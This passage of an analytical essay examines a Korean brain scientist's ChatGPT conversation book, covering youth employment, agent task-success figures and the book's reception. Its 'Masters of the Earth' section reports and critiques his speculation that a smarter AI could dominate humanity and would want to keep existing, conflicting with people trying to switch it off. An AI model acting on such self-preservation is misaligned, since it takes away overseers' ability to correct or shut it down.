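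The fall in youth employment could also reflect causes other than AI, including a shrinking young population, heavy hiring after the pandemic, and Korean employers' existing preference for experienced staff. The count also begins four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. However, the pattern across industries points to AI. In the 2025 figures, youth employment fell by an average of 15% in exposed fields where AI could more easily take over the work, but by 9% where the work still needed human judgement.

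This fits Kim's prediction only in part. Oh Samil, who heads the bank's employment research team, says that young people use AI more than anyone else. If skill with AI decided who kept a job, they should have done well. Oh's explanation is that junior staff do routine work from manuals and instructions, which AI can easily replace, while senior staff rely on experience and on dealing with people. The bank grouped people by age rather than AI use, so Kim may still be right about two lawyers of the same age. A firm may even hire no trainee because its 55-year-old lawyer uses ChatGPT well. But that trainee loses out because the firm no longer needs a junior to do the work, so learning to write better prompts would not have helped much.

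It also complicates Kim's plan to have experts check what machines produce. Experts mostly begin as juniors and learn to spot bad drafts by writing many themselves. Oh doubts that companies will keep cutting off their own supply of talent to save money in the short run. He may be right, but hiring figures don't yet show a change.

### Masters of the Earth

Kim was more concerned with humanity's place in the world than with jobs. In the April 2023 essay, he wrote that the real meaning of generative AI is that a future in which a more capable being replaces *Homo sapiens* as "master of the Earth" no longer seems impossible. He put this cautiously, without a date or probability. He based it on his belief that larger models gain unexpected abilities, which led him to ask what a model ten, a hundred or a million times the size of ChatGPT could do. He also asked what value and role people will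 have when they are no longer the smartest beings on the planet. He left that question open and called for serious thought about the future of humanity as a whole.

In his October 2024 column on whether AI will want a self, Kim argued that intelligence has always been power, which he defined as the ability to impose on others something they do not want. No chicken wants to be fried, but people fry chickens because people are smarter. He suggested that if the Earth had a constitution, its first sentence might be that the smartest being can change the planet as it likes. A machine smarter than us would be in that position, so everything would depend on what it wanted.

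The chicken is a good example of how the weaker party can suffer without anyone hating it, but it is less convincing as proof that intelligence equals power. The cleverest people do not run most countries, and a clever human alone in a forest without tools would not last long. Humans dominate other animals largely because they cooperate and pass on what they know, as Kim half acknowledges when he calls human intelligence collective. A very intelligent machine would likewise need some way to act, such as money, computers, equipment or people willing to do what it asked. Whether a smarter machine would end up in charge therefore depends on what we connect it to, which Kim doesn't discuss.

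Kim uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs to work out what the AI would want. He strikes out food, love and esteem, and keeps safety and self-actualisation. The column ends with a peaceful AI that meditates on having a self of its own and has no wish to massacre anyone. But Kim has already argued that such an AI would want to keep existing to finish its tasks. A calm temperament would not remove the conflict if people tried to switch it off, and would not by itself protect weaker beings.

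The same column describes AI's effect on human identity and dignity as its most profound, ahead of its effects on industry, defence and international politics. This is plausible as a prediction about how people will feel, since many take pride in belonging to the cleverest species. But if it were a claim about what people are worth, it would imply that a slow learner has less dignity than a chess champion. We don't think that, so it's hard to see why a clever machine should reduce anyone's dignity.

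In May 2026, on the KBS2 programme "Problem Child in House", the presenter Hong Jin-kyung said that she had got annoyed with ChatGPT and it had suddenly answered with emotion. Kim replied that AI may have autonomy in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031, Financial News reported. He also worried that young people were starting to talk to their friends as if they were writing prompts, and that people would use their brains less. In 2023 he had expected Excel to change more than anything else. He now suggested that in 30 years people might pay for Excel lessons as mental exercise.

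"Autonomy" can mean that a system works for hours without help, or that it chooses its own goals. By the first meaning, Kim's forecast already looks too slow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents' ability is very uneven. They succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code for running finished models.

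An agent with a 46% success rate would have about a 2% chance (0.46⁵) of completing five such tasks in a row without any corrections. The real figure should be higher because agents can retry and repair their work, and the success rate had doubled in seven months. These results don't measure autonomy in the second sense, because people chose the tasks. Hong's story isn't evidence of it either, since a chatbot can write an emotional reply without wanting anything.

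Kim's remedies do not cover the future he warns about, in which experts can no longer check a machine's work because they no longer understand the subject better than it does. He proposes no law, research programme or limit on development instead. His only advice for a world under AI rule, given half-jokingly to KBS2 viewers, is that addressing chatbots in polite Korean might improve the chances of survival. He said that sharing this advice was his biggest mistake on YouTube, because he should have been the only one using the polite forms.

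## How the book was received in Korea

Kim's book went on sale as many books about ChatGPT were coming out. Hwang reported that Yes24, Korea's largest online bookseller, counted 17 of them in February 2023, including preorders. Yes24's sales of such books were 3.4 times as high in January as in December, and for February Hwang gives a factor of 94.5. Hwang gives no separate figures for Kim's book.

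Growth that steep mostly reflects a tiny starting figure, because ChatGPT was brand new in December and there were hardly any books about it. If Yes24 had sold, hypothetically, 20 copies that month, it would have sold 68 in January. Hwang's wording leaves unclear whether the factor of 94.5 compares February with January or with December, so February sales would have been either 6,426 or 1,890 copies, an average of 378 or 111 for each of the 17 titles. Kim's book went on sale on the last day of February, so apart from preorders it can have added very little to that month's total.

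### A book by ChatGPT alone

On 22 February, six days before Kim's book came out, Snowfox Books released *45 Ways to Find the Purpose of Life* with ChatGPT as its only author. Seo Jin, who runs the company and planned the book, had worked in publishing for 18 years and wanted to know how much of a publishing team AI could replace. In an interview published in Asia Business Daily as *Emergence of AI Authors Brings Major Changes to Publishing Industry*, she said ChatGPT generated the manuscript on 14 and 15 February, Snowfox checked it on the 16th, printing began on the 17th, and the books reached the warehouse on the 21st.

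Seo gave ChatGPT the title and the theme of each chapter, and used its first answers. She had expected about 5,000 characters per chapter. ChatGPT wrote about 3,000 in English, which became about 1,000 in Korean. Some shrinkage was inevitable because each Korean character stands for a whole syllable. But Seo thinks a persuasive section of a printed book needs 3,000 to 5,000 characters, so her readers got at most a third of that.

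More than 50 media outlets covered the book. Advance orders from distributors exceeded the first printing, and within two days of publication Snowfox was printing 4,000 more copies. Seo, however, told The Asia Business Daily that ChatGPT was better thought of as a good assistant for organising material than as a professional author. Daum News' *ChatGPT's first book in Korea* quotes her calling the answers "plain" and the book "an experimental work". She doubted that books with ChatGPT as main or sole author would hold readers' interest for long, and she did not plan a second one.

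Her verdict partly reflects how she questioned ChatGPT. Kim also got plain answers when he asked only once, and his conversations became livelier because he kept asking. His format also helps readers by showing them the question behind each answer. Anyone who reads that ChatGPT would put people in jail can also read what Kim had just asked it. A self-help book in continuous prose leaves out the prompts, so the advice seems to come from an author with views about life.

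### Newspapers and lecture halls

The press mainly reported what Kim said about his book on 27 February. The Asia Business Daily asked in its headline whether ChatGPT would replace authors, journalists and professors, and cited Kim and Seo in answering that it would not. Hwang's article in the Korea Herald, published three weeks after the press conference, reported the Yes24 figures and used Kim's book as its main example. The subheading of the original version described a conversation about ChatGPT's "potential and the need for better communication with AI", which is close to Kim's summary.

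Both articles are news reports, not reviews. They retell striking exchanges but include no independent reader's opinion and no assessment of ChatGPT's answers as philosophy. No sales rank, book prize, retailer's reader rating or critical newspaper review of the book has been found. Seoul's Gangseo district called Kim a bestselling author that May, but it did not say which of his books had sold well, and he had written several popular ones before this one.

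On 20 March, Kim gave an invited two-hour talk at UNIST entitled "Coexistence of Humans and Machines: How Will the World Change with ChatGPT?" UNIST announced that he would base it on the book, and opened it to the public, with 50 seats and a live stream for people who registered. The venue was Jigwan Seoga, a humanities space devoted to meditation. In the headline of *Coexisting with ChatGPT, How Will the World Change?*, Asia Business Daily wrote that the lecture "draws attention", but the article appeared before the event and mostly repeated UNIST's announcement.

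Two months later, Gangseo district offered parents a lecture by Kim on its YouTube channel, free and without registration, from 25 May to 8 June. It was the 171st in a series the district had run since 2007, and its title referred to the opportunities and risks of generative AI "that parents should know first". According to The Asia Business Daily, the district introduced Kim by citing both his month of conversations with ChatGPT and one of his books, on teaching children to read before the age of 12. By then, people evidently wanted a brain scientist's advice on what to do about ChatGPT at home, and the book of conversations had made Kim an obvious person to ask.

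### Students who had to read it

A few ordinary readers left detailed responses. Gyeongsang National University set Kim's book, along with one on robots and work and one on war and medicine, for the student section of its 2023 reading contest. Gyeongsang National University Library's *2023년 독서후기공모전 독후감 수상집* (2024), a collection of the winning entries, contains three essays on Kim's book out of 13 that won student prizes. All three won prizes in the lowest class. The judges were grading the essays, so the results are little evidence of what they thought of the book.

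The essays also describe exchanges that the newspapers left out. A business student writes that when Kim asked ChatGPT how it would respond to a declaration of love, it recommended a psychiatric hospital. It also told Kim that people imitate emotions too, such as when they laugh along to fit into a group. The student compared ChatGPT to a stiff person who knows a great deal, but came to think that love between a person and a machine was more likely than it had seemed in the film *Her*. The student thought such a machine might be good company for lonely old people, but that perfect conversation partners might also make everyone else talk to each other less.

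A student of Korean literature noticed that ChatGPT often said it could not do something because it was a machine, and asked whether it had learned this from its data or specialists had made it say so. OpenAI trained ChatGPT using human ratings, so the second explanation is at least partly right. The student also argued that a machine has no reason to want to resemble people, and that the idea that it would is a piece of data produced by human wishes. This is a fair objection to Kim's later column on AI wanting a self of its own.

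The third essay, by a student training to teach Korean, applies Kim's lesson about wording more sharply than the press did. In February 2023, the president of Seoul National University told graduates that he had asked ChatGPT what the university's students should do after graduating, and that it had advised them to use what they had learned there to help others. The essayist found this charming until a professor asked the class whether it made them uncomfortable. The professor had asked ChatGPT the same question about a provincial university, and it had replied that the choice depended on each student's goals. The essayist concluded that ChatGPT had absorbed Korea's ranking of universities from what people say and write, and admitted to having absorbed it too, which was why the speech had not made the essayist uncomfortable.

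The essay changes only the name of the university, which is a good design and better controlled than Kim's change from a bare question to a role prompt. But it reports only one answer for each version. If ChatGPT recommended helping others in 3 cases out of 10 whatever the university, a pair like this would occur by chance 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). Collecting thirty answers to each version would have taken an afternoon and shown whether the name made a difference.

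The judges criticized some entries on the two AI books for offering only slogans such as "we must not depend too much on AI", and others for being so cautious that they had no character, a complaint Kim had also made about ChatGPT.

### Three chatbots review the book

The Korean journal *Literacy Research* (리터러시 연구) published the only known scholarly review of the book, in volume 14, number 3. Its entry in the Kyobo Scholar database does not include the reviewer's name. Before giving an opinion of the book, the reviewer asked ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's new Bing, which ran on GPT-4, to review it, and then compared their reviews.

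According to the abstract of the *Literacy Research* review, ChatGPT's text introduced the book, described its structure and topics, discussed the chatbot's limits and significance, and ended with an overall judgement. It flowed well, but the reviewer found no fresh point of view in it. Bard repeated the same vocabulary and kept starting sentences with "also" (또한), which the reviewer took as confirmation that chatbots favour general summary over individuality. Bing did best, quoting specific content from the book, which made its text more credible, and naming its sources, which the reviewer attributed to an awareness of intellectual property.

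The ranking probably has more to do with what each program could look up than with how well it wrote. ChatGPT's training text was older than the book, so unless the reviewer pasted in passages, the program had little more than the title to work from and could not have written a specific review without inventing details. Bing could search the web, where press reports and the publisher's description were available, and it gave references because Microsoft had built it to link to the pages it used. It is unclear from the abstract whether Bing's quotations were accurate, and a chatbot's invented quotation can look as credible as a real one.

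One review from each program also cannot show what that program can write. A chatbot that produced something fresh one time in five would usually look dull in a single trial. As far as the abstract shows, the reviewer simply asked for a review, much like the bare questions Kim began with. Asking for a hostile review by a philosopher who thought the project misguided would probably have produced a more opinionated text. The experiment does fairly show what an ordinary user got from a simple request in 2023. It lacks a human comparison, though, and plenty of human reviewers also introduce the book, list its topics, mention a limitation and finish with a judgement.

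In the rest of the review, the reviewer argues that asking and answering create meaning only when driven by curiosity about oneself, other people and the world. Keeping a conversation going then takes literacy in a broad sense, which includes reading between the lines, imagining what fills the gaps and seeing how the parts relate to the whole. The reviewer compares this to *nunchi* (눈치), the Korean word for sensing what others think or want without being told, which lets a person understand much more than is said.

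The journal's English version of the abstract has "recognizing heat" where the Korean means "recognizing ten", because *yeol* can mean either "ten" or "heat". This looks like a machine translation error, and someone following the sense of the passage would not make it. But training on next-token prediction also rewards choosing the right meaning of a word from its context, and a current model would very likely translate this one correctly.

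Kim's own conversations weaken the case that only people have *nunchi*. In the exchange about heaven and jail, ChatGPT was, if anything, too quick to take a hint. The reviewer's point about curiosity is stronger. Kim wanted to find out how far ChatGPT could go, but nothing in the reported exchanges suggests that ChatGPT was curious about him.

The reviewer ends by calling on people to ask "why" rather than "what", and to rely on chance and the concrete circumstances of life instead of thinking in probabilities. The reviewer says the humanities teach people to tell an individual voice from a "probabilistic parrot" that imitates one. Asking "why" is more useful for examining one's own thinking than for detecting a machine. Someone who asks why a punishment is just has to decide what would count as a good reason, and may notice when the answer does not supply one. The question would not expose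 a chatbot, because a chatbot explains as fluently as it describes, and its explanations can be wrong even about its own arithmetic.

"확률적 앵무새" is the usual Korean rendering of "stochastic parrot", critics' established name for language models, so neither Kim nor the reviewer coined it. The reviewer puts the phrase in quotation marks immediately after praising Kim's conclusion in "Epilogue II", so Kim may have used it there. But the reviewer may equally well be marking a familiar expression, and the epilogue line that Hwang quotes mentions an echo and a mirror.

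### The book on "Homo promptus"

Kim's later book with the choreographer Kim Hye-yeon continues the theme through interviews with 15 people, among them an evolutionary biologist, a novelist and the head of an AI chip company. Librairie Coréenne's *between humans*, a bookseller's page carrying the publisher's description, says that generative AI received information about the interviewees and that the book prints its answers next to theirs. The 2023 conversations included no such human answers for comparison. The film director Kim Tae-yong thought ChatGPT's answer lacked an "aura", which he connected with time. The linguist Shin Ji-young, whose chapter is about "Homo promptus" and the art of questioning and commanding, says the most important skill in the age of AI is learning to connect more deeply with people.
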